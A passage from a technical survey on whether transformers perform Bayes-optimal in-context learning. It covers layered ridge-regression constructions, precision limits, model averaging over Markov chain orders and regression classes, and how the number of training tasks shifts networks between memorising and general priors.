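For $\Lambda = I$ this is $N/(N+d+1)$ times the identity, the same answer as above with $\sigma^2 = 0$. The gap from ridge regression therefore comes from the architecture, and more training cannot remove it. The theorem also implies that some error remains however long the prompt is. A layer trained on prompts of 16 noiseless examples with eight weights multiplies by 0.64, so with unlimited examples in the prompt its predictions would approach only 64% of the correct values. Zhang and colleagues note that this error disappears only if the training prompts get longer too.

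A single layer is optimal in one limit, though. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) let the number of examples $n$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ grow together, with $\sigma^2/n$ fixed at $r$. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, $X^\top X/n$ approaches the identity, so no chance correlations remain to be corrected. The ridge estimate becomes $g/(1+r)$, and the layer's multiplier $c$ also tends to $1/(1+r)$.

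Raj and Reddy prove that, under a Gaussian prior, adding layers does not help in this limit if the total amount of information the layers can pass between positions is fixed. The posterior covariance under such a prior does not depend on the outputs, so one layer's results never change what the next should measure. They also construct a prior for which depth does help. Its weight vectors correspond to paths through a branching tree, and a deep network can use early layers to identify the branch and later ones to measure only directions within it. For a Gaussian prior and prompts of ordinary length, the benefit of depth comes from computing the matrix inverse.

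### How several layers could compute the ridge predictor

A network with several layers can approach the inverse step by step. Gradient descent on the ridge objective repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[\sum_{i=1}^n (w_t \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i + \lambda w_t\right] .$$

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, construct a transformer in which each layer carries out one such step:

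1. Every position holds its own example, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and a copy of the current weights $w_t$.
2. The attention score between a position and example $i$ is the residual $w_t \cdot x_i - y_i$, and the value is $x_i$. Summing over examples gives the sum in the update.
3. The layer adds the result, suitably scaled, to $w_t$. After the last step, one more layer computes $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$.

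The construction replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero. One head can handle positive residuals, another can handle negative residuals, and a third can supply the term $\lambda w_t$, so each layer needs at most three heads.

Bai and colleagues prove that about $2\kappa \ln(B/\varepsilon) + 1$ layers are enough to bring the network's prediction within $\varepsilon$ of the ridge prediction. Here $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X + \lambda I$ divided by the smallest, which measures how uneven the inputs are, and $B$ is the largest prediction the network has to make. For Gaussian priors and inputs, they deduce that a depth proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough to bring the expected loss within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal loss, provided that the prompt is not too short.

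This construction proves that a transformer can approximate the optimal predictor, but it is not a very plausible model of what trained networks do. For 16 examples, eight weights and a penalty of 0.25, $\kappa$ is typically around 29, and the bound for an error of 1% of $B$ is about 270 layers. Gradient descent with the best fixed step size would need about 67 steps to reduce every component of the error to 1% of its initial value. Akyürek and colleagues' largest networks had 16 layers.

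Faster methods exist. One is Newton's iteration for the inverse of $A = X^\top X + \lambda I$, which improves an estimate $M$ by

$$M_{k+1} = M_k\,(2I - A M_k) .$$

Each step squares the error $I - AM_k$, so the same problem would take seven steps instead of 67. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method of this kind rather than gradient descent.

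A network could also calculate the inverse directly. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates a known inverse when one more example arrives, using multiplications and a single division. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers can perform one such update if the width of the network grows as $d^2$, enough to store a matrix. The trained networks seem to have needed less width, since for eight weights a width of 16 was enough to produce predictions similar to ridge regression. Processing the examples one at a time would also take a separate block of layers for each.

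For a single input variable and an intercept, the inverse reduces to one division. The least-squares prediction at a new input $u$ is

$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar{x}) ,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ their covariance with the outputs. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, constructs a transformer with two layers, two heads and a width of four that gives this answer to any desired accuracy. The first layer computes the means and subtracts them. The second computes $C$ and $V$, and layer normalisation does the division. This operation, a standard part of transformers, divides a vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. If the vector contains $V$ and $-V$ along with two much smaller entries proportional to $C$, its standard deviation is nearly proportional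 to $V$, and the small entries become proportional to $C/V$.

The sums must exclude the query position because its output is missing. An earlier version, Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), included it and was accurate only for prompts with many examples. The later version uses a mask to exclude it.

Hagiwara also reports an experiment in which training found the masked construction under favourable conditions. The network had linear attention, it was trained to match the least-squares predictions, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights encouraged a sparse solution. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find a closed-form solution, but it gives little indication of what a standard transformer does when trained on raw outputs in 8 or 20 dimensions.

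### Numerical precision

If each layer carried out one step of an iterative solver, adding layers should keep improving accuracy up to the limits of computer arithmetic. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with five weights and 20 examples. At first the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent, but then it levelled off. Networks with 64 layers were hardly better than those with 32, and the mean squared error stayed near $10^{-8}$, almost a million times the error that gradient descent can reach in 32-bit arithmetic.

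The level of the plateau depends on the set-up. In an earlier workshop paper, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues reported a plateau at $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem partly to multiplication, which every step of gradient descent requires. An eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers still had an error of about $10^{-6}$, and they prove that one layer of softmax attention cannot represent even squaring exactly. The other cause is random variation between batches of training data, which obscures the gradient once the loss is very small. Networks built entirely from polynomial operations can represent gradient descent exactly, but with standard training their error also stopped falling at about $10^{-5}$. With a training procedure that reduced the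 effect of this noise, three-layer polynomial networks learned a single gradient step with an error of about $10^{-13}$. Applying such a network repeatedly solved least-squares problems with an error of about $10^{-12}$.

A plateau at $10^{-8}$ hardly matters for the Bayesian account, because an excess error of that size has no practical effect on the loss when the outputs have a noise variance of 0.25. The plateau is better evidence against the idea that the network runs a standard solver, and so is the network's response to rescaling. With weights, and therefore outputs, ten times their usual size, any predictor that is linear in the outputs would have 100 times the squared error, but the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of $10^8$.

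### Gradient descent or Bayesian inference?

Some researchers describe in-context regression as gradient descent and others as Bayesian inference. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) constructs attention weights that perform a gradient step and reports that training finds them in simple networks. In deeper networks, it identifies an accelerated version of gradient descent called GD++. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies gradient steps rescaled by a learned matrix, like $\Gamma$ in the one-layer model. For standard Gaussian inputs, the best single layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error, starting from zero weights with step size $c$.

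These descriptions do not necessarily conflict, because "Bayesian" describes the function from prompts to predictions and "gradient descent" describes a procedure for calculating it. In the earlier noisy example with two weights, the posterior mean of each weight was $4/9 \approx 0.444$. Gradient descent on the ridge objective, starting from zero with a step size of 0.3, moves both weights to 0.30, 0.40, 0.43 and 0.44 in its first four steps and converges to $4/9$. A network that ran it for long enough would make Bayes-optimal predictions, as would one that used Newton's iteration or the Sherman–Morrison formula.

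*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) combines the two views, using the Bayesian one to describe the target of training and the algorithmic one to explain how a transformer can learn it. Identifying which procedure a transformer uses requires evidence from inside the network or from how its errors change with depth. Akyürek and colleagues could recover $X^\top y$ from earlier layers than the estimated weights, but this doesn't identify the procedure, because several of the candidates compute the two in that order.

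The gradient-descent account conflicts with the Bayesian one when it also specifies the loss or limits the number of steps. Suppose three measurements of a single weight give 1, 1 and 4. All have the same noise variance, but the noise in the first two has a correlation of 0.9, so together they carry little more information than one. Gradient descent on the ordinary squared error converges to the mean, 2. A Bayesian with a nearly flat prior who knew about the correlation would count each of the first two measurements about half as much as the third and estimate 2.46. Gradient descent could reach that estimate only if its loss took the correlation into account.

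Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, use correlated noise to separate the accounts more generally. In their task, a hidden quantity changes over time and is observed with noise that is correlated from one step to the next. They compare the Bayesian predictor with predictors that minimise a pooled squared error as if the noise were independent. According to their theorem, the excess error of the pooled predictors is larger by a factor that grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. In an experiment with a related family of tasks, a simplified version of Mamba came close to the Bayesian predictor, while a transformer with one layer of linear attention levelled off at a higher error.

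The result is stronger evidence about the pooled predictor, which is a weak baseline, than about transformers. Zhang and Xing's version of this predictor takes the sum of the $k$ observations in the context and divides it by $k + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty. The hidden quantity in their task fluctuates around zero, so with a long context this prediction tends to zero, whatever the latest observations were. They assume that transformers behave like this predictor, based on the earlier work on gradient descent. A transformer with several layers and position information could give recent observations more weight, and the argument from the training loss implies that it would benefit from doing so.

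Bai and colleagues tested this more directly by training a single transformer on a mixture of linear regression tasks with noise standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, without labelling the noise level. No single ridge penalty is optimal for both levels, so gradient descent on one fixed ridge objective cannot be optimal for both. Given 20 in-context examples, the transformer came close to the Bayes-optimal error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained at only one level were nearly optimal at that level but worse at the other.

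A network could achieve this in more than one way. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that fits ridge regression with several penalties in parallel, then selects one by testing them on held-out examples. The Bayes-optimal predictor instead averages the two ridge predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its noise level. The two methods are easiest to tell apart on short prompts, because once the prompt makes the noise level clear, both rely almost entirely on the same penalty.

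## Does the match survive when the form of the task is also unknown?

In most of the experiments so far, the optimal predictor was built for a known kind of process and inferred only its parameters from the prompt. Bai and colleagues' regressions with two possible noise levels were an exception. If a prompt may come from a first-order or a third-order chain, or from regressions with different numbers of nonzero weights, the optimal predictor also has to infer the kind of process. Transformers trained on such mixtures usually come close to the optimal predictor, although some hidden structure takes more layers and training to learn.

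### Averaging over model classes

Suppose that a prompt comes from one of several classes of model, and that class $s$ has prior probability $p(s)$. The posterior predictive is then an average of the forecasts that would be optimal for each class alone:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_s p(s \mid x_{1:t})\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, s), \qquad p(s \mid x_{1:t}) \propto p(s)\, p(x_{1:t} \mid s) .$$

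Statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*. The weight of a class depends on its *marginal likelihood*,

$$p(x_{1:t} \mid s) = \int p(x_{1:t} \mid \theta, s)\, p(\theta \mid s)\, d\theta ,$$

which is the probability of the prompt averaged over all the tasks in the class. The class is just one more unknown part of the task, so the argument from the training loss applies as before.

When two classes fit equally well, this average gives the simpler one an advantage. Take chains with two states, A and B, and uniform priors on every row. As with a coin of uniformly distributed bias, a row with $a$ moves to one state and $b$ to the other contributes $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$ to the marginal likelihood. A first-order chain has two rows, and a second-order chain has four, one for each pair of preceding tokens. Suppose that 80 tokens follow the first two, and that each of the eight possible triples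 occurs ten times. Every frequency is then one half, so the best-fitting chain of either order gives the 80 tokens a probability of $2^{-80}$. The marginal likelihoods still differ:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{first order})}{p(x \mid \text{second order})} = \frac{(20!\,20!/41!)^2}{(10!\,10!/21!)^4} \approx 7.1 .$$

The second-order class includes many chains that behave very differently after AA and after BA. Those chains give this prompt a low probability, which lowers the class's average.

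A prompt can have the same bigram counts and still follow a second-order pattern. In the lower half of the table, the next token matches the token two places before it three quarters of the time, whatever the context.

| Tokens predicted | Repeats the token two places before | Odds, first order to second order |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | half the time | 2.0 to 1 |
| 80 | half the time | 7.1 to 1 |
| 16 | three quarters of the time | 1 to 2.5 |
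| 80 | three quarters of the time | 1 to 2,800 |

If the two classes start out equally likely, the second-order class has a posterior probability of 0.71 after 16 tokens with the pattern. If the last two tokens are AA, the second-order forecast for another A is 4/6 and the first-order forecast is 1/2. The optimal forecast is their average weighted by posterior probability, which is 0.62. After 80 tokens, this average is nearly equal to the second-order forecast.

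Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, use a standard approximation for long prompts. For a chain of order $s$ with $k$ states and $T$ tokens,

$$\ln p(x \mid s) \approx \ln p(x \mid \hat{P}_s) - \frac{k^s (k-1)}{2} \ln T ,$$

where $\hat{P}_s$ is the best-fitting chain of that order. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If the data really have the higher order, the advantage in fit grows in proportion to the length and eventually outweighs the penalty. The approximation ignores constant factors, which can be large: for the 80 tokens without a pattern, it gives odds of 80 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

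### Chains of different orders

Deora and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 300-token sequences from three-state chains, half of them first-order and half third-order. A third-order chain has 27 rows in its transition matrix, so a prompt contains about 11 observations of each row, compared with 100 for a first-order chain. The network's last prediction was closest to the bigram frequencies on new first-order prompts, and to the frequencies of what had followed the last three tokens on third-order prompts. A two-layer network trained on first- and second-order chains also adapted to the order of the prompt.

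This preference for the simpler class depended on the training data. When networks trained only on third-order chains were given a first-order prompt, bigram frequencies were not the closest match to their predictions. The Bayesian account predicts this, since a class with zero prior probability still has zero probability after any prompt.

Some of the networks fell well short of the optimum. One with six layers and 30-dimensional vectors learned to use bigram frequencies on first-order prompts but never learned the third-order statistics. In larger networks, the third-order statistics became harder to learn as the share of first-order sequences in training rose towards 90%, and predictions on third-order prompts tended to stay close to bigram frequencies. The prior cannot explain this, because a 90% prior on first-order chains adds only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log odds, which 300 tokens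 from a third-order chain would normally outweigh easily. Larger batches, which contain more third-order sequences per training step, reduced the problem, so the cause was probably the optimisation.

These comparisons use raw frequencies as benchmarks, not the averaged predictor. As with Bai and colleagues' two noise levels, long prompts cannot reveal whether a network averages over the classes or picks the likelier one. The experiments therefore show that transformers can identify the order, but they hardly test how transformers weight each class while the order is still uncertain.

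Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fit both of two rules, copying the first bit of the input and taking the majority of three other bits. On queries where the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 mostly copied the first bit. This result is consistent with a preference for simpler rules, but nobody can calculate how strong that preference should be without knowing GPT-4's training distribution.

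### Regressions with an unknown number of weights

In the second set of experiments by Deora and colleagues, half of the regression problems had $d$ standard Gaussian weights. In the other half, only the first $d/2$ weights were random and the rest were zero. There was no noise. The optimal estimate is a posterior-weighted average of two least-squares solutions:

$$\hat{w} = p(d/2 \mid X, y)\, \hat{w}_{d/2} + p(d \mid X, y)\, \hat{w}_d .$$

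Here $\hat{w}_{d/2}$ uses only the first half of each input and sets the remaining weights to zero. When several weight vectors fit, each solution is the shortest of them.

With $n \le d/2$ examples, both classes can fit any outputs. Given the inputs, the outputs are Gaussian under either class, which gives the marginal likelihood

$$p(y \mid X, s) = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12 \lVert \hat{w}_s \rVert^2\right)}{(2\pi)^{n/2} \sqrt{\det(X_s X_s^\top)}} ,$$

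where $X_s$ contains the first $s$ columns of $X$. For example, take two weights and the single input $(1, 1)$ with output 1. The one-weight solution is $(1, 0)$, with density 0.242, and the two-weight solution is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with density 0.220. The simpler class has a posterior probability of 0.52, so the optimal estimate is about $(0.76, 0.24)$.

With $d/2 + 1$ noiseless examples, the optimal predictor can tell whether a problem has $d/2$ or $d$ random weights. If it has $d$, the probability that $d/2$ weights fit all the outputs exactly is zero. A perfect fit by the simpler class therefore gives that class a posterior probability of 1, and any misfit rules it out. Deora and colleagues derive this preference for the simpler class with an approximation for large $d$, but it is exact for noiseless data. With $d = 10$, the optimal predictor needs six examples to solve the simpler problems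 and ten to solve the others. On a simpler problem with six examples, full ten-dimensional least squares would still have an expected error of 2, compared with 5 for always predicting zero.

Twelve-layer transformers trained with $d = 10$ and $d = 20$ showed this preference. When the number of examples was between $d/2$ and $d$, their predictions on the simpler problems were much closer to the half-dimensional solution than to the full one. On the full problems, they followed the full solution. A network trained only on the full problems followed the full solution on both kinds.

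In an earlier experiment, Panwar and colleagues compared a transformer with the averaged predictor directly. Their regressions had ten weights. The first was exactly 3 in one class and exactly −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were standard Gaussian in both. After one noiseless example, the log odds in favour of the first class are

$$\frac{6\, x_1 y}{\sum_{j \ge 2} x_j^2} .$$

If $x_1 = 1$, $y = 3$ and the other squared inputs sum to 9, the log odds are 2 and the first class has probability 0.88. The optimal estimate of the first weight is $3 \times 0.88 - 3 \times 0.12 \approx 2.28$, a value that no training task has. A network that first chose a class and then solved the regression would estimate 3.

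Panwar and colleagues inferred the transformer's implied weights from its predictions on extra inputs. These weights nearly matched those of the averaged predictor at every prompt length, including short prompts that left the class uncertain. This match is better evidence of averaging than a correct choice of class on long prompts. For mixtures that included neural networks or decision trees, they mostly compared the transformer with transformers each trained on one class, which gives weaker evidence of optimality.

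Another of their experiments used sums of sine and cosine waves. When every training function could contain all ten frequencies, the transformer had no preference for low ones. The researchers then mixed ten classes with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10, so that the lowest frequency was present in every class and the highest in only one. With few examples in the prompt, this transformer favoured low frequencies, and training data weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference. A transformer's apparent preference for simple functions in context can therefore reflect little more than how common those functions were in training.

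### Sharing evidence between contexts

The choice between orders does not have to be all or nothing. The prior that D'Angelo and colleagues used to make contexts with the same last token behave similarly is a *hierarchical Dirichlet prior*. They draw a base distribution $\pi_0$ over the next token, then a row for each single token, and finally a row for each pair:

$$\pi_b \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta_1 \pi_0), \qquad \pi_{ab} \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\eta_2 \pi_b) .$$

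The rows for all pairs ending in $b$ are centred on the same parent, $\pi_b$. A large $\eta_2$ keeps them close to it, and a small one lets them vary. If the parent were known, the optimal forecast after the pair $ab$ would be

$$\frac{c_{ab,j} + \eta_2\, \pi_{b,j}}{N_{ab} + \eta_2} ,$$

which adds $\eta_2$ imaginary observations in the proportions of the parent. The parent is unknown in practice, so the optimal predictor has to average over its posterior, and no simple formula exists.

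The induction heads of D'Angelo and colleagues approximate this average through the partial matching described earlier. An earlier position gets a weight of $e^{\beta_1 + \beta_2}$ if both preceding tokens match the current pair, $e^{\beta_1}$ if only the more recent one does, $e^{\beta_2}$ if only the older one does and 1 if neither does. A hand-built network with only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to adjust predicted as well as fully trained transformers. The trained weights had $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, which suits a prior in which pairs that share their more recent token share a parent.

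It is unclear how far these networks are from the optimum, because they were compared with rules that add a fixed constant to every count. With fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the head cannot be optimal at every prompt length, because partial matches accumulate along with exact ones as the prompt grows, while the number of imaginary observations in the formula stays at $\eta_2$.

### Variable-order chains

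In a variable-order chain, the number of earlier tokens that matter depends on what those tokens are. For example, with tokens a, b and c, the next token might depend on only the last token if it is b or c, but on the last two if the last is a. A *context tree* represents this rule, and each leaf holds the next-token probabilities for one context. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning...* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2024) draws random trees by starting from the empty context. Each context stops growing with probability $\rho$ and otherwise branches into one longer context for every possible earlier token, up to a maximum order $D$. The probabilities at each leaf have a Dirichlet prior.

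For three tokens and $D = 5$, there are about $6 \times 10^{25}$ trees, far too many to average over one by one. *Context-tree weighting*, an algorithm from data compression, computes the average exactly from only 364 contexts. For each context $s$, let $P^e_s$ be the marginal likelihood of the tokens that followed it, if they all came from a single row. Starting from the longest contexts, where $P^w_s = P^e_s$, the algorithm computes

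$$P^w_s = \rho\, P^e_s + (1 - \rho) \prod_q P^w_{qs} ,$$

where $qs$ is the context $s$ extended by one earlier token $q$. The first term covers trees in which $s$ is a leaf, and the second covers all trees in which it branches. The value for the empty context is the marginal likelihood of the whole prompt under the prior over trees. Zhou and colleagues show that the resulting forecast for the next token is a weighted average of $D + 1$ smoothed forecasts, one for each possible length of context from 0 to $D$.

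They trained transformers on sequences of 1,536 tokens with these settings and $\rho = 0.15$. A one-layer transformer was only slightly better than the unigram predictor. Transformers with two or more layers followed the optimal loss fairly closely throughout the sequence. Extra layers brought small gains, which seemed to level off at four layers. Networks without feed-forward layers did considerably worse, although they are sufficient for chains of a fixed order.

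The feed-forward layers probably matter because the weights of the six forecasts depend on counts, while attention returns proportions. Zhou and colleagues construct a transformer that recovers the counts by multiplication. For example, the number of times "ba" occurs is the length of the prompt, times the share of tokens that are "a", times the share of those that follow "b". Two layers collect the statistics and convert them, and $D$ more layers carry out the recursion.

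That makes seven layers for $D = 5$, so the two-layer networks must use some approximation. To investigate it, the researchers fixed the attention layers by hand and trained only the feed-forward and output layers after them. The loss rose as they withheld more information about the counts. An ordinary two-layer transformer performed about as well as the version given all the counts, which suggests that its feed-forward layer learns approximate weights without computing the full recursion.

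### Unknown dependencies between positions

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of hidden structure. Each token after the first depends on one earlier position, its parent, which need not be the position just before it. A prompt contains $L$ example sequences with the same parents, followed by a new sequence to predict. The transition matrix $P$ stays the same throughout training, so the network can store it in its weights and has to infer only the parents.

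If every earlier position is equally likely to be the parent of position $h$, the posterior probability that the parent is $h'$ is

$$\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln P(x_h^l \mid x_{h'}^l)\right)}{\sum_{r<h} \exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln P(x_h^l \mid x_r^l)\right)} ,$$

where $x_h^l$ is the token at position $h$ in example $l$. Suppose that a two-state chain copies its parent with probability 0.9, and that one candidate agrees with position $h$ in nine of ten examples while another agrees in seven. The odds in favour of the first candidate are $9^2$, or 81 to 1.

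The posterior has exactly the form of softmax attention. In Wei and colleagues' construction, the first layer gathers the tokens that share a position across examples. The second layer scores a pair of positions by summing entries of $\ln P$, so its attention weights are the posterior probabilities of the candidate parents. A trained network learned a score matrix close to $\ln P$, apart from shifts that cancel in the softmax. Its loss in selecting parents approached that of the Bayesian average but stayed above it.

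With continuous data, a simplified two-layer network could not represent the Bayesian average, because the log density contains the squared length of the candidate parent, while the network's scores contain only products of the candidate and the token that depends on it. In the experiments, the gap between the network and the average was noticeable with few examples and small with about 20.

### Predicting the response to interventions

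Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of chains with 64 tokens, without labeling each sequence with its family. After four tokens, the loss of two-layer networks was about 0.02 bits per token above that of the averaged predictor. For four-layer networks, the gap was 0.005 bits in one run and 0.0025 in another.

A small average gap can hide large errors on rare prompts, and it does not show which features of the data the network uses. Feder and Urbanke therefore derived the Bayesian predictor's behaviour in specific situations and compared it with the transformer's. Some of these tests change the source of the data and are harder to pass, because the network was never trained to match the Bayesian predictor on such data.

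One test used 64-token chains in which, as in their 16-token experiment, each token stands for a pair of independent coordinates, but the table linking tokens to pairs stayed the same throughout training. At test time, the researchers randomly permuted the token labels, so that the two coordinates, read with the old table, were no longer independent. The Bayesian predictor can fit only a product of two chains, and some of its extra loss never disappears:

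$$R_\infty = \mathbb{E}\left[ \log_2 \frac{P(U', V' \mid U, V)}{P(U' \mid U)\, P(V' \mid V)} \right] ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the current coordinates and $U'$ and $V'$ the next ones. In the harder of two settings, this limit was 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss over a predictor that knew the chain was 2.299 bits, and a two-layer transformer's was 2.309 bits. Smoothed bigram counts over all 64 tokens would eventually learn the permuted chain, so the transformer's persistent error is good evidence that it relied on the product structure.

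In another test, one or both of the coordinates' transition matrices changed after 256 tokens. Because the coordinates are independent, two changes should raise the Bayesian predictor's loss by twice as much as one. For the transformer, the predicted increase from two changes was 0.345 bits and the measured increase was 0.350 bits. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and alike would show the same doubling. The transformer's loss also stayed close to the Bayesian value before and after the change, which is more specific evidence of Bayesian prediction.

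Two further tests used chains whose rows all derive from one unknown base distribution, so transitions from other tokens helped predict what would follow a token appearing for the first time. Eight-layer transformers used that evidence almost optimally, with a loss within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor's. In the setting with the most concentrated rows, predictions based only on token counts were 0.21 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor's after 64 tokens.

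The last test measured the value of token order by comparing a transformer trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled copies. When both were tested on the same ordered sequences, the transformer trained on ordered data had a loss 0.263 bits lower after 64 tokens. The Bayesian calculation gave a difference of 0.262 bits, and both figures had a standard error of about 0.03. When every row of the transition matrix was identical, so that order carried no information, the transformer trained on ordered data did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled data, as the Bayesian calculation also predicted.

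The two-layer transformer matched the Bayesian predictor less closely on short prompts with permuted labels. Their losses differed by 0.209 bits after 32 tokens but were nearly equal after 1,024. Four-layer networks with the same training budget reduced the 0.209-bit difference to 0.062 bits.

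## Which prior does a transformer use after training on a finite set of tasks?

Most of the experiments so far drew a new task for every training sequence. When training instead reuses a fixed set of tasks, the predictor with the lowest expected training loss has a prior that contains only those tasks. Transformers trained on a few dozen linear regression tasks behave like that predictor. Those trained on tens of thousands behave as if their prior were the full Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, although a prior containing only the training tasks would give a lower training loss.

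### The memorizing predictor

Suppose the experimenters draw $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ before training. Each training prompt then uses one of them, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise, so tasks recur during training even though no prompt repeats.

Every task has prior probability $1/M$, so its posterior probability is proportional to its likelihood. The posterior mean of the weights is

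$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m\, w^{(m)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell_m}, \qquad \ell_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - w^{(m)} \cdot x_i\big)^2\right) .$$

This is the *memorizing predictor*, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error". Before any examples, it uses the plain average of the training vectors. As examples arrive, it gives more weight to the vectors that fit them best. For Markov chains, the equivalent predictor averages the $M$ training matrices, weighting each by the probability it gives to the prompt.

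A case with one weight shows how far this can be from the ridge predictor. The training tasks are $+1$ and $-1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new task with a true weight of 0.5. It contains four examples, all with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The squared errors add up to 1 for the task $+1$ and to 9 for the task $-1$, so

$$\ell_{+1} = e^{-2}, \qquad \ell_{-1} = e^{-18} .$$

The odds in favour of $+1$ are $e^{16}$, or about 9 million to 1, so the memorizing predictor estimates the weight as 1.0 to six decimal places. The ridge predictor for a standard Gaussian prior estimates it as $2/(4 + 0.25) \approx 0.47$. More examples of the same kind would bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5 and the memorizing predictor's estimate even closer to 1.

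The ranking reverses on prompts from the training tasks. If the true weight is $+1$, the memorizing predictor has an expected squared error of about 0.0001 after four examples with $x = 1$, compared with 0.06 for ridge. The training loss measures error only on these prompts, so training favours the memorizing predictor.

The memorizing predictor needs longer prompts to tell tasks apart when there are more of them. Identifying one of $M$ equally likely tasks takes $\ln M$ nats of information, and a prompt provides $\frac12 \ln \det(I + X^\top X/\sigma^2)$ nats about a Gaussian weight vector. With eight weights and noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, prompts provide enough information on average after about 3 examples for 64 tasks, 7 for $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384) and 13 for $2^{20}$ tasks (about a million). The memorizing predictor's advantage over ridge on the training tasks therefore shrinks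 as $M$ grows.

The predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks also does worse on new tasks, and this disadvantage shrinks more slowly as the number of training tasks grows. In eight dimensions, the expected squared distance from a new Gaussian vector to the nearest training vector is roughly 1.1 with $2^{14}$ training vectors and 0.4 with $2^{20}$, compared with an expected error of about 0.26 for the ridge predictor after 16 examples. Halving the squared distance takes about 16 times as many tasks in eight dimensions and about 65,000 times as many in 32 dimensions.

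### From 64 tasks to a million

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on between one and $2^{20}$ tasks with eight weights each, a noise variance of 0.25 and up to 16 examples per prompt. Their main network had eight layers and represented each position with 128 numbers. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, or 128 million prompts in total. That is about 2 million prompts per task with 64 tasks, and about 122 per task with $2^{20}$ tasks.

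They tested each network on new prompts from its training tasks and on prompts from new Gaussian tasks. They also measured the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of the memorizing and ridge predictors. This comparison is useful because two predictors can have similar errors but make different predictions.

Networks trained on up to about $2^6$ tasks had nearly the same error on those tasks as the memorizing predictor, whose error is the lowest possible, but they did much worse than ridge on new tasks. With more training tasks, the networks' predictions became less like the memorizing predictor's and more like ridge's, on both training and new tasks. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge as $M$ grows, but the networks came close to ridge with far fewer tasks.

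The networks trained on many tasks therefore did much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks, and somewhat worse on their own training tasks. This shows that the two priors still give clearly different predictions at $2^{14}$ tasks, so the results can't be explained by a large set of tasks sampling the Gaussian distribution well enough to make those predictions the same.

Raventós and colleagues also tested the networks on weight vectors that lay between two training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. A task midway between the two is far from both. Networks trained on $2^5$ or $2^{10}$ tasks did not solve these intermediate tasks optimally, but a network trained on $2^{15}$ tasks did. The memorizing predictor failed on them for all three numbers of training tasks.

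### Where more data changes its effect

The networks might have been undertrained. With 128 million prompts, a network trained on many tasks gets fewer prompts per task, and it might match the memorizing predictor if it got more. To test this, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and increased the number of prompts, first by doubling and quadrupling the batch size, then by doubling the number of steps.

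| Number of training tasks | Effect of more prompts per task |
|---|---|
| Up to about $2^{14}$ | Predictions move towards the memorizing predictor, and from $2^{10}$ tasks also clearly away from ridge |
| $2^{15}$ and above | Predictions move towards ridge, on training tasks and new tasks |

The change of direction lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and Raventós and colleagues call it the *task-diversity threshold*. The threshold is the same for both ways of adding data. When the researchers changed the batch size and adjusted the number of steps to keep the number of prompts constant, the networks' behaviour did not change, so the amount of data seems to be what matters.

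At $2^{15}$ tasks, the largest batches gave the network more than 15,000 prompts per task, and its predictions were still becoming more like those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues conclude that if this trend continued on both sides of the threshold, the gradual shift from one predictor to the other would become a sudden jump in the limit of unlimited prompts per task. This conclusion extrapolates from a fourfold increase in data. A network above the threshold might also stop generalizing under much longer training. In the solvable model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a specialized solution eventually replaces the general one.

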